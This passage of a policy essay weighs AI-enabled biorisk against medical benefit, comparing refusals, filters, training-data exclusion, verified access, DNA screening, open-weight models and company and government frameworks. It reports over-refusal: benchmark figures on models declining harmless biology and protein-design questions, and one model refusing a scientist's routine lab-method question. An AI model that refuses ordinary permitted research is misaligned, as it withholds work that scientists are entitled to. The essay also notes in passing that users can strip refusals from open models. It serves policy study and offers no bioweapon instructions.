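| Catastrophe aversion, γ = 1.5 | 31% | impossible |
| Maximin, if the worst case is worse with AI | no cut is enough | no cut is enough |

Vaccines save about three million lives a year, equal to roughly 5 per cent of the world's annual deaths. Under every rule in the table down to γ = 1.2, AI would justify the added danger if it did half as much good as vaccines. Only maximin and an extreme form of catastrophe aversion give the opposite result, and the case for either is weak when the deaths are in the millions. The dismal theorem has no row because its result depends on the chance of extinction and the value of survival, and nobody knows either.

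The choice of rule matters more for a particular safeguard, because its harms and benefits may be close. The hypothetical safeguard described earlier prevents 500 expected deaths from attacks each year but causes 1,000 deaths by slowing research, so it does more harm than good if only expected deaths count. If the risk of an epidemic counts double and the 1,000 deaths are certain, the harm and benefit are equal. If γ is 1.1, the 500 deaths count as about 2,200, and the safeguard is clearly worth having.

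## Safeguards and what they cost

Companies have already released capable AI models, and people have copied some of them onto their own computers, so no decision made now can bring back a world without AI. Companies and governments still face narrower decisions, such as whether a company's next model will answer a certain kind of question about viruses, or whether a government will require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. For each safeguard, the relevant comparison is between the additional risk it removes and the benefit lost by adopting it.

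If only lives count, a safeguard is worth having when

r × d > b

where r is the cut in the yearly chance of an epidemic, d is the average number of deaths in one, and b is the number of lives lost each year because the safeguard blocks or delays useful work.

The value of r depends on which other safeguards exist. Suppose that filters in AI models stop half of all attempts and that checks on DNA orders stop 60 per cent. If the two work independently, 20 per cent of attempts get past both. The DNA checks would remove 60 per cent of the risk on their own, but only another 30 per cent of the original risk once the filters are in place. If the attackers who beat the filters are also the best at beating the DNA checks, the checks add even less.

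### How much risk safeguards might remove

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the 2025 survey of experts and forecasters, puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enables half of all non-experts to make a live virus, and at 0.4 per cent if safeguards are added, a cut of 0.85 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the risk as 1.5 per cent with more capable AI and 0.4 per cent with safeguards as well, which suggests a cut of 1.1 points, but the 1.5 per cent is for a different scenario, in which AI does well on the written virology test.

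The next table shows these cuts as expected deaths avoided each year. It uses death tolls of 100,000, the survey's minimum for an epidemic, and 2.5 million, the average in Righetti's analysis. The last column assumes that AI medicine prevents 1 per cent of the world's deaths, or 620,000 a year, and shows what share of that benefit would have to be lost to cancel the gain from the safeguards.

| Cut in yearly risk | Deaths avoided at 100,000 per epidemic | At 2.5 million per epidemic | Loss of medical benefit that cancels it |
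|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points | 1,100 | 27,500 | 0.2% to 4.4% |
| 0.85 points | 850 | 21,250 | 0.1% to 3.4% |
| 0.09 points | 90 | 2,250 | 0.01% to 0.4% |

The bottom row is for readers who doubt the scenario in which AI lets half of all novices make a virus. No trial has come close to showing this. The experts thought AI of that kind would add 0.95 points to the risk and that safeguards would remove 0.85 points, or about nine-tenths of the increase. If AI adds only 0.1 points, safeguards that remove the same proportion would lower the risk by 0.09 points.

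At $8.75 million a life, the gain in the middle row is worth between $7 billion and $186 billion a year, which would pay for a great deal of checking. Lost medical progress is a more serious concern than the money, because slowing AI medicine by a few per cent could cancel the whole gain.

The package the experts had in mind was also demanding. Developers would have to keep the most advanced models proprietary and protect them against prompts meant to bypass their safeguards, and the major economies would have to make DNA suppliers screen both customers and orders. No country has all of these measures in place. Anyone who wants to keep advanced open-weight models can't count on the full 0.85 points.

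### Refusals and filters

A developer can train a model to decline dangerous requests and add a separate program that reads questions and answers and blocks some of them. Most large developers do both. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this layering and notes that a measure's effectiveness may depend on how the public gets access to the model.

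A filter can fail by answering a dangerous question or by refusing a harmless one. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in 52 models. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 398 questions that a model should not answer for the general public and 144 that it should. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4 per cent of the dangerous questions but answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones. The most permissive model refused 5.6 per cent of the dangerous questions. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions.

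Stricter safeguards have led models to refuse some harmless questions too, but how many apparently varies. Sonnet's wrong refusals clustered on questions close to risky subjects, and most of the other strict models answered over 85 per cent of the harmless set. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. Two other models became 12 and 15 percentage points more permissive over the same weeks, so a safeguard that a company adopts voluntarily can also weaken without anyone announcing it. These refusal rates don't show how much an answer would have helped an attacker.

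*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider spread of refusal rates in protein design, which is central to modern drug discovery. Its 141 requests came in sets of three, identical except that the target protein was harmless, borderline or dangerous. Nineteen models refused between 0.1 and 94.6 per cent of them. The model that best distinguished the harmless targets from the dangerous ones ranked only seventh for refusals overall. On this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at telling them apart, because it refused more of the harmless requests but no more of the dangerous ones. Even the requests about dangerous proteins had a legitimate research purpose, so it isn't obvious that a model should have refused them.

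A wrong refusal does more damage when AI agents do the work, because a person can rephrase the question but an automated workflow stops. Weidener and colleagues mention an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task they received.

Working scientists complain that safeguards block legitimate questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes asking several models about a laboratory method for analysing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered. Quick, an expert on the method, gave the open models' answers between 60 and 85 per cent and Opus 5's 75 per cent, and one of the best answers cost five cents.

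That is a single question, graded by the person who wrote it. Still, it weakens the arguments both for and against refusals. The refusal hindered the scientists very little because another model could do the job, and for the same reason it protected nobody. Refusals hinder research and protect people most when the refusing model is much more capable than anything else people can use.

Better-aimed filters may block less legitimate research. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screen built for AI agents that plan changes to genomes. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. By the 3/n rule used earlier for years without an attack, the true rate of wrong refusals is below about 1 per cent, provided the plans resemble real research and are independent of one another. They were variations on fixed templates, so the real rate could be higher. The result also does not show how many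 dangerous plans the screen would catch, because a screen that approved everything would have refused none of the legitimate plans either.

Nobody has measured how many people die because filters wrongly refuse researchers' questions. Suppose that a twentieth of AI's medical benefit depends on questions near the boundary, that filters wrongly refuse a quarter of those questions, and that the researchers have no other way to get answers. The loss would be 1.25 per cent of the benefit, or 7,750 of the 620,000 lives. That is far more than the 850 deaths avoided if epidemics are small, but far fewer than the 21,250 avoided if they are large. On these made-up but not absurd figures, whether strict filters are worth having depends on the size of the epidemics they prevent and on whether biologists can get their answers another way.

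### Leaving data out and letting biologists in

Marshall and colleagues propose three levels of access. Developers would leave a very narrow set of the most dangerous topics out of the training data, and models would refuse to discuss them with general users. Verified scientists could ask about a second set of topics, which are useful in research but could be misused. Everyone could ask about everything else, which is nearly all of biology.

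Unlike a filter, leaving data out of training still protects against a user who may find a way to make a model ignore its instructions, because the model never learned the material. The protection is also part of the model's files, so it remains in open-weight releases. It is weaker for anything that a capable model could work out from related subjects or look up in published papers. It also withholds the knowledge from legitimate users, such as vaccine developers. That is a reason to keep the excluded set small, and not to follow Manheim's suggestion of dropping the microbiology of infectious disease altogether.

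Verified access deals with that problem by checking the person instead of the question. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. To use it, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). At first only business customers in the United States qualified. Eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait nearly five months, until OpenAI opened the scheme worldwide in September.

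OpenAI's help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, describes a Rosalind Academic Plan for laboratories at American universities only, with separate eligibility and verification rules, and states that buying a subscription does not bring access. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and some other research abilities from general use in its most capable model.

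The five-month wait probably caused few deaths, since people outside the scheme still had OpenAI's ordinary models and a free set of research tools. A permanent exclusion would cause more deaths, especially if it shut out small or poorly funded laboratories that work on diseases drug companies neglect.

Verification works well against novices but poorly against insiders such as Bruce Ivins, who worked in a biodefence laboratory and would have passed any such check. If AI shifts most of the risk from trained biologists to people without their training, as in Righetti's model, verification will become more useful as models improve. It also requires the company to know who is using its model. In one of Anthropic's five cases, dozens of scientists reached Claude through a third-party platform. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked those users without being legally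 required to.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A supplier can compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to want the DNA. These checks work whichever AI the customer used, including an open-weight model, and they apply to trained biologists as well as novices.

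Edward You, who worked on the question for the FBI, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that officials had to ask what people were ordering and with what intent. They produced voluntary guidance in 2010 and made much more progress on identifying what was ordered than on determining intent.

American policy has just become stricter. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules that oblige anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suppliers must:

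- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- confirm who their customers are
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The rules, which take full effect in October 2027, also cover machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy came 15 months after its deadline, and its main weakness is that it does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals. A lone actor is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers with many federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but they are not required to. A future president could also withdraw the policy.

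Only Congress can close that gap, and as of mid-November 2026 it had passed neither of the two bills before it, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and tests by people posing as attackers.

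Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour, alongside Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA makers. The DNA makers have a commercial reason to support it, since firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense. AI companies may also prefer a rule that falls on another industry, though that doesn't make it a bad rule.

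Germs cross borders, so American law can offer only partial protection. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American screening efforts with those in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to the American market. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate buyers to get, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026).

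Screening seems to burden scientists less than refusals do, because it delays only the few orders that raise questions and leaves scientists free to ask an AI whatever they like. However, 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, relays a warning from Kevin Esvelt of MIT that the new policy will create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals.

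### The dispute over open-weight models

When a developer finds that a model on its own servers is more dangerous than it thought, it can tighten the filters the same day. It can't do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and they can also remove the model's refusals. Even unmodified open-weight models have weak refusals. In Marshall and colleagues' test, the best one refused 47.1 per cent of the dangerous questions, half the rate of the strictest closed models.

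Open-weight models currently trail the best closed models by some months, so a filter on a closed model delays a danger more than it prevents it. Suppose the gap is six months. In the survey's scenario, six months without safeguards adds about 0.4 percentage points of risk, or roughly 10,600 expected deaths at 2.5 million per epidemic. The filter could prevent at most that many deaths before an open model with the same abilities appeared, and only once for each new level of danger, not every year. DNA screening and vaccines would still help after open models caught up.

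One argument for open-weight models is that they serve people whom other arrangements leave out. A clinic can run one on its own computers, without sending patients' records abroad or applying to a company for access, and nobody can raise the price or withdraw the service. Outside researchers can examine how the model works and test its safety without the maker's permission. Openness also stops a handful of companies from deciding alone which questions scientists may ask, which is a realistic worry given the refusals that Constantinides and Quick complain about.

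Opponents of open release can accept these benefits and still object to particular releases. Most of the benefits come from models that are good at medicine, programming and languages, and a developer could leave the most hazardous virology out of such a model without making it much less useful to a clinic. The harm a release does also depends on what people can already download. A model no better at biology than existing open ones adds almost nothing to the danger, however capable it is in other areas, while the first to give novices real help in a laboratory adds a great deal. It makes sense to test that model for longer before release and to release the others without the extra testing. But it is hard to identify that model in advance because laboratory trials lag more than a year behind the models.

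Many biological design tools are open too. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of nine kinds of safeguard, told Owens that she worries more about open tools and data from universities than about drug companies, which already keep much of their data and software private. She doesn't regret the openness, since biologists share data to cure diseases. She suggests building large new collections of data for medicine and reserving the most easily misused parts for legitimate scientists.

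Kaelber, who uses AI to engineer viruses for medicine, thinks that stronger safeguards on chatbots will do little about specialised tools like the ones he uses. He also shows that restricting those tools would hold back medical research. In 2022 about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins worked in the laboratory, and by 2025 about half did, so a small team can now make progress that was out of reach a few years ago. That helps a start-up looking for a treatment for Huntington's disease, but it could also help a malicious team. Kaelber expects the cures to arrive before the harms. However, a lone actor with no training may be unable to use the specialised tools without a chatbot, in which case safeguards on chatbots would achieve more than he expects.

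### Building defences first

Safeguards on AI and DNA aim to prevent an attack, while other measures, such as ventilation and air filters in offices, schools and trains, limit the spread of an airborne germ after its release. If each infected person infects 1.4 others on average, one case leads to about 29 in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air cuts transmission by 30 per cent, the average falls to 0.98, and the outbreak slowly dies out. Few real outbreaks are this close to the threshold of 1, but slower spread also gives hospitals and vaccine makers more time.

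Surveillance, such as testing sewage for unfamiliar germs, also gives responders more time, because it finds outbreaks earlier. If cases double every four days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner is an eighth of the size. Faster vaccines then shorten the time people go without protection.

These defences cost money, but they don't require anyone to refuse to answer a scientist's questions, and they would save lives even if no lone actor ever attempted an attack. On the assumptions used earlier, having vaccines within 100 days would save an expected 80,000 lives a year from natural pandemics as large as COVID-19. That is nearly four times the 21,250 that the survey's whole package of safeguards would save if each epidemic killed 2.5 million people. Kaelber likewise considers the ability to counter known viruses the cornerstone of defence against misuse of AI.

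*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats detection, readiness and recovery as ways to deter attackers, and the RAND study takes a similar view of public health. A state that expects its weapon to fail may not build one. It is less clear that someone who wants to kill at random would know about defences such as air filters, but the defences would still reduce the number of deaths.

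Bostrom calls this approach differential technology development. Society tries to get protective technologies before dangerous ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. A related argument by You is that using AI to expand biosecurity's solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threats.

The order matters because the world is exposed from the time a new danger arrives until the defence against it is ready. Suppose AI will be able to coach novices in one year and good defences will take three, leaving two years of exposure. Holding back all AI for six months would shorten that by a quarter and, in the survey's scenario, avoid about 10,600 expected deaths. But if AI medicine could save 620,000 lives a year, the same delay would mean 310,000 people die who could have been saved. Holding back only the hazardous virology, and only from unverified users, would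 avoid many of the same expected deaths while losing a small fraction of those 310,000 lives. Spending more to finish the defences six months sooner would shorten the exposure just as much, without delaying any medicine.

An easy first step is to let defenders use a powerful model before the public does. Vaccine developers, public health agencies and DNA screeners could have it for the months before open-weight models catch up, and schemes such as GPT-Rosalind already make this possible. But it is often hard to separate defensive uses from harmful ones. A tool that predicts how a virus might escape an existing vaccine helps to design the next vaccine, and might also help someone trying to defeat the current one. Defences also tend to gain funding after an epidemic and lose it a few years later, so a plan that relies on them has to last through the years between epidemics.

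## How companies and governments decide what risk is acceptable

The value of a safeguard depends on the chance of an attack, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Companies and governments still have to decide which models people may use. Most rely on written limits, few of which involve comparing the risk with the benefits.

### The companies' rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decides whether a model rates High in biology by comparing the help it gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. It may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous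 new threat, and OpenAI promises to halt development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The fixed 2021 baseline keeps small increases in risk from one model to the next from adding up unnoticed, but the framework gives no number for "sufficiently". An internal group of senior staff makes a recommendation based on the model's abilities, the threat, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. Benefits are not on that list, although the group tries to recommend the least disruptive measures. Leaving them out prevents anyone from getting a dangerous model through the test by promising cures, but it also gives OpenAI no way to tell when a safeguard blocks so much good research that it does more harm than good.

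Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. For models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy sets no common unit for comparing risks and benefits. The chief executive and one other officer make the final decision, so the company judges whether a release is good for the world while also earning money from it.

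Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated the strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, though it still expects to meet the standard for known biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as more honest than retaining promises the company would not keep in practice, but warns that competitors may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

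OpenAI is also changing its rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced the rewrite in August after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It also paused some training and added monitoring that uses about 20 per cent more computing power. The old rule therefore had an effect, but a company that sets its own limit can also change it as soon as it becomes burdensome.

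The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that critics focus less on such policies' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the open questions. That was good advice for a young field. Two years later, it also matters whether a company changes a limit because of new evidence or because a model is about to cross it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also leaves much of the decision to companies. Those that sign it must assess the risk of biological weapons, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, allow a safety margin and hold back any model that fails to meet the criteria. The code does not set a maximum probability for an epidemic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit the code and Californian law. Its systemic risks include foreseeable and material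 risks of severe harm, so OpenAI meets the European requirement partly with a threshold it wrote for itself.

### Where the GovAI estimate falls

Righetti concludes that AI able to coach novices would cause severe harm by OpenAI's definition. The estimated 12,000 extra deaths a year clearly meet the threshold of thousands of deaths. Those deaths are valued at about $105 billion, which exceeds the $100 billion threshold Righetti uses but arguably not OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". Using the mean of about 50,000 extra deaths instead gives about $440 billion, which meets both thresholds.

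OpenAI's definition of severe harm is based on how bad a harm is, not how likely it is. Every epidemic in Righetti's study kills more than 10,000 people, so all of them qualify as severe. The danger therefore deserves attention, but the definition doesn't specify how unlikely it must become before a company can release a model.

The British government places each danger in its National Risk Register on a grid with five bands for likelihood and five for impact. For deliberate attacks, it assesses likelihood over a two-year period. The top impact band starts at 1,000 British deaths. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people worldwide would fall in that band, since it would kill about 21,000 people in Britain if deaths were proportional to population. Righetti finds that AI would move the risk into a more worrying category.

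The register does not cover benefits or which risks are acceptable, because its purpose is to help people prepare. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It considers a yearly risk of death below one in a million broadly acceptable. For a member of the public, it considers a risk above one in 10,000 intolerable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For an accident that kills 50 or more people, the regulator considers a yearly risk above one in 5,000 intolerable.

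| | Today | With AI that can coach novices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lone-actor epidemic in a year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Chance in two years | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Likelihood band in the British register | 0.2% to 1% | 1% to 5% |
| Each person's yearly risk of death | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 590,000 |
| Against the one-in-a-million line | below | slightly above |
| Against the one-in-5,000 line for large accidents | 7 times over | 50 times over |

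Lone actors are barely a concern under the British limit on each person's own risk, even with better AI, but they are already an intolerable risk under the limit on the chance of a large accident. The regulator meant the second limit for a single industrial site, so it is too strict when applied to every AI user in the world. Still, the choice between the two limits affects the verdict more than AI's entire effect, which Righetti estimates as a sevenfold increase.

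### The dispute over gain-of-function research

The closest precedent is the argument over experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to learn how pandemics begin. An accident in such a laboratory might start one. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby estimated that risk in four steps:

1. Records from American high-security laboratories suggested a 0.2 per cent chance a year that somebody in a laboratory would become infected.
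2. Models of outbreaks suggested a 5 to 60 per cent chance that the infection would then spread widely.
3. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of a pandemic for each laboratory in each year.
4. A pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so at the higher probability the expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

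The bottom of that range equals Righetti's estimate of today's risk from all the world's lone actors, so if Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, even a few such laboratories were at least as dangerous as all those actors combined.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did this kind of work, replied in 2015 with a calculation of the same type. He argued that average accident rates did not apply to his laboratory because its precautions were so strict, and concluded that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk was at least three million times as high.

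Six precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it a millionfold if they failed independently, but one careless or exhausted worker might defeat several at once. Righetti points to a similar disagreement over the risk of nuclear terrorism. Matthew Bunn's illustrative 2006 model put the chance of an attack within ten years at 29 per cent. John Mueller counted 20 obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome, and even if it had a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each one, its chance of success would be about one in a million.

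The American government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments in October 2014 and hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study their risks and benefits. Gryphon's 2016 report did not settle whether the benefits justified the risks. The accident data were too poor for Gryphon to estimate the absolute probability of an accident, so it mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones. It described the benefits in words and did not put them on the same scale as the risks.

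Officials then avoided the disputed number. An advisory board recommended extra scrutiny for a small subset of experiments, and in December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review for those experiments. Reviewers had to ask whether the likely benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The government adopted a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. COVID-19 and the suspicion that it came from a laboratory probably did more to change the policy than the estimates of accident rates, which had hardly improved in the meantime.

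Reviewing each case was practical because there were few proposals and the government could refuse to fund them, but AI companies do not need a federal grant to release a model. Gryphon's method and OpenAI's 2021 baseline are both relative comparisons, which can show that one thing is more dangerous than another but not whether either is safe enough.

### What the American government decided in 2026

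In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

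Early access lets officials learn about a danger, but they still have to decide how much of it to accept. In November 2026, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have a threshold for biological risk or whether they consider AI's benefits.

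In September, six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves", along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism. Inglesby, who helped start the argument over laboratory accidents, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

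*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making such review compulsory. Its outline for a law covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also rejects the question of whether AI's benefits are worth a fixed risk of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology.

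David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company was shaping the rules to suit itself, Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. There is some basis for this suspicion. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. A leaked Anthropic draft bill would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. But a government with the power to stop risky training could stop Anthropic's too. Exempting small developers whose models are far from dangerous would address much of the complaint about cost, but not the one about state law.

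### Who has to prove what

A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For most other products, the authorities have to show that something is dangerous before they can remove it from sale. When evidence is poor, the outcome often depends on which side has to prove its case.

The same evidence can lead to a model being released or blocked, depending on who has to prove what. In the Active Site trial, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of AI on novices' completion rate, expressed as a ratio, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which means no effect, so if a regulator had to prove that AI helps novices before restricting it, the trial would not be enough and the release would be allowed. The interval also includes 2, so if a developer had to prove that AI does not double novices' success, the trial would again fall short and the release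 would be forbidden.

A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6 per cent. Developers have a reason to pay for such a trial under the second rule but not the first, which is a good argument for putting at least part of the burden on them. They also know the most about their models. But a developer cannot prove that a model is harmless, so a rule requiring proof of zero risk would block useful models for ever.

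Requirements that appear binding can also leave the burden where it was. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were unfinished at the deadline. With too few staff, the centre would often miss the deadline, and models would be released before testing was complete.

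Somebody also has to judge the developer's argument. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends at least one qualified independent evaluator for each leading developer. This would help most if the developer could not choose a friendly evaluator.

### When experts differ a hundredfold

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent. The ordinary average is about 0.5 per cent, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1 per cent. If an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, expected deaths are about 12,600 a year using the ordinary average and 2,500 using the geometric mean.

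When two experts disagree about a risk, the ordinary average of their estimates makes sense if one of them is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are making errors around the same true value. In the gain-of-function dispute, the ordinary average of Fouchier's figure and the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's is one pandemic in 20,000 years of laboratory work, while the geometric mean is one in 18 million years. An expert who gives an absurdly low number can at most halve the ordinary average but can reduce the geometric mean almost without limit, so the geometric mean is dangerous when anyone involved has an interest in the answer.

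Sunstein's break-even analysis often avoids the need to choose an average. At $8.75 million per death prevented, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth about $1.1 billion a year on the lower estimate (125 expected deaths prevented) and about $109 billion on the higher one (12,500). Both experts should support the safeguard if it costs less than $1.1 billion a year and reject it if it costs more than $109 billion. They need to settle their disagreement only for safeguards whose cost falls in between, which may well include many of the important ones.

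### The most optimistic developer

Even a careful company can do little to reduce the risk if another company releases the same ability without safeguards. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes what happens when any one of several well-meaning people can act for all of them. Each estimates the action's value with some error, and the one with the highest estimate goes ahead.

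Suppose that releasing a certain open-weight model would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each developer's estimate follows a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a given developer wrongly believes the release would do good is then 16 per cent. If there are n developers and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

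1 − 0.84^n

The risk is 58 per cent for five developers and 82 per cent for ten, even though none of them in this example is reckless. Real developers also expect to profit from a release, which probably makes them err towards optimism. But they read the same studies and hire from the same universities, so their errors are partly shared, and adding more developers raises the risk less than the formula implies.

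One remedy is to act only if most of the group would. The chance that at least three of five developers make the same mistake is about 3 per cent. Competing companies can't easily vote on each other's releases, but a common regulator or shared standard could have a similar effect. But if any one of the five could veto a release, a beneficial one with a true value of +1 would have a 58 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked.

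The curse also weakens promises of restraint. Anthropic in effect cites it as the reason for changing its policy, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier warning that patchy enforcement could put responsible companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without one, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

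This reasoning is hard to defend for the first model with a dangerous ability, when the company is only predicting that someone else would soon release one. If every company reasons this way, they will make their own predictions come true.

### Deciding without agreed probabilities

People who disagree about a risk can still agree on what would be worth finding out. Suppose a safeguard causes 1,000 deaths a year by slowing research. The safeguard would prevent 5,000 deaths a year from attacks if AI can coach novices, but only 100 if it can't. A conclusive trial would show which is true, and so whether the safeguard saves more lives than it loses.

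A sceptic who sees a 10 per cent chance that AI can coach novices expects the safeguard to prevent 590 deaths, too few to justify adopting it without the trial. The trial offers a 10 per cent chance of learning that the safeguard would save a net 4,000 lives a year, so it is worth 400 expected lives a year to the sceptic. Someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent would adopt the safeguard now, for an expected net gain of 1,550 lives. The trial would raise that gain to 2,000, so it is worth 450 lives to this person. The two should therefore value the trial almost equally, even though they would make opposite decisions today.

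Evidence is useful only if some result would change somebody's decision, and it is less useful if it arrives late. Experts at a Federation of American Scientists meeting saw slow testing as the main obstacle to reducing the risk, and the federation lists a rapid evaluation centre among its policy options. It also warns against assuming that impressive answers on a screen mean real ability, or that today's obstacles will last.

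Governments and companies can also agree in advance how they will respond to a trial's result. For example, they could agree that a fourfold rise in novices' success would trigger a check on every user who asks about hazardous virology. Sceptics who are sure that no trial will show such a rise give up little by agreeing, and alarmists get the protection if they are right. The agreement has to name the trial, the threshold and the person who judges the result, or the two sides will start arguing again once the result is known.

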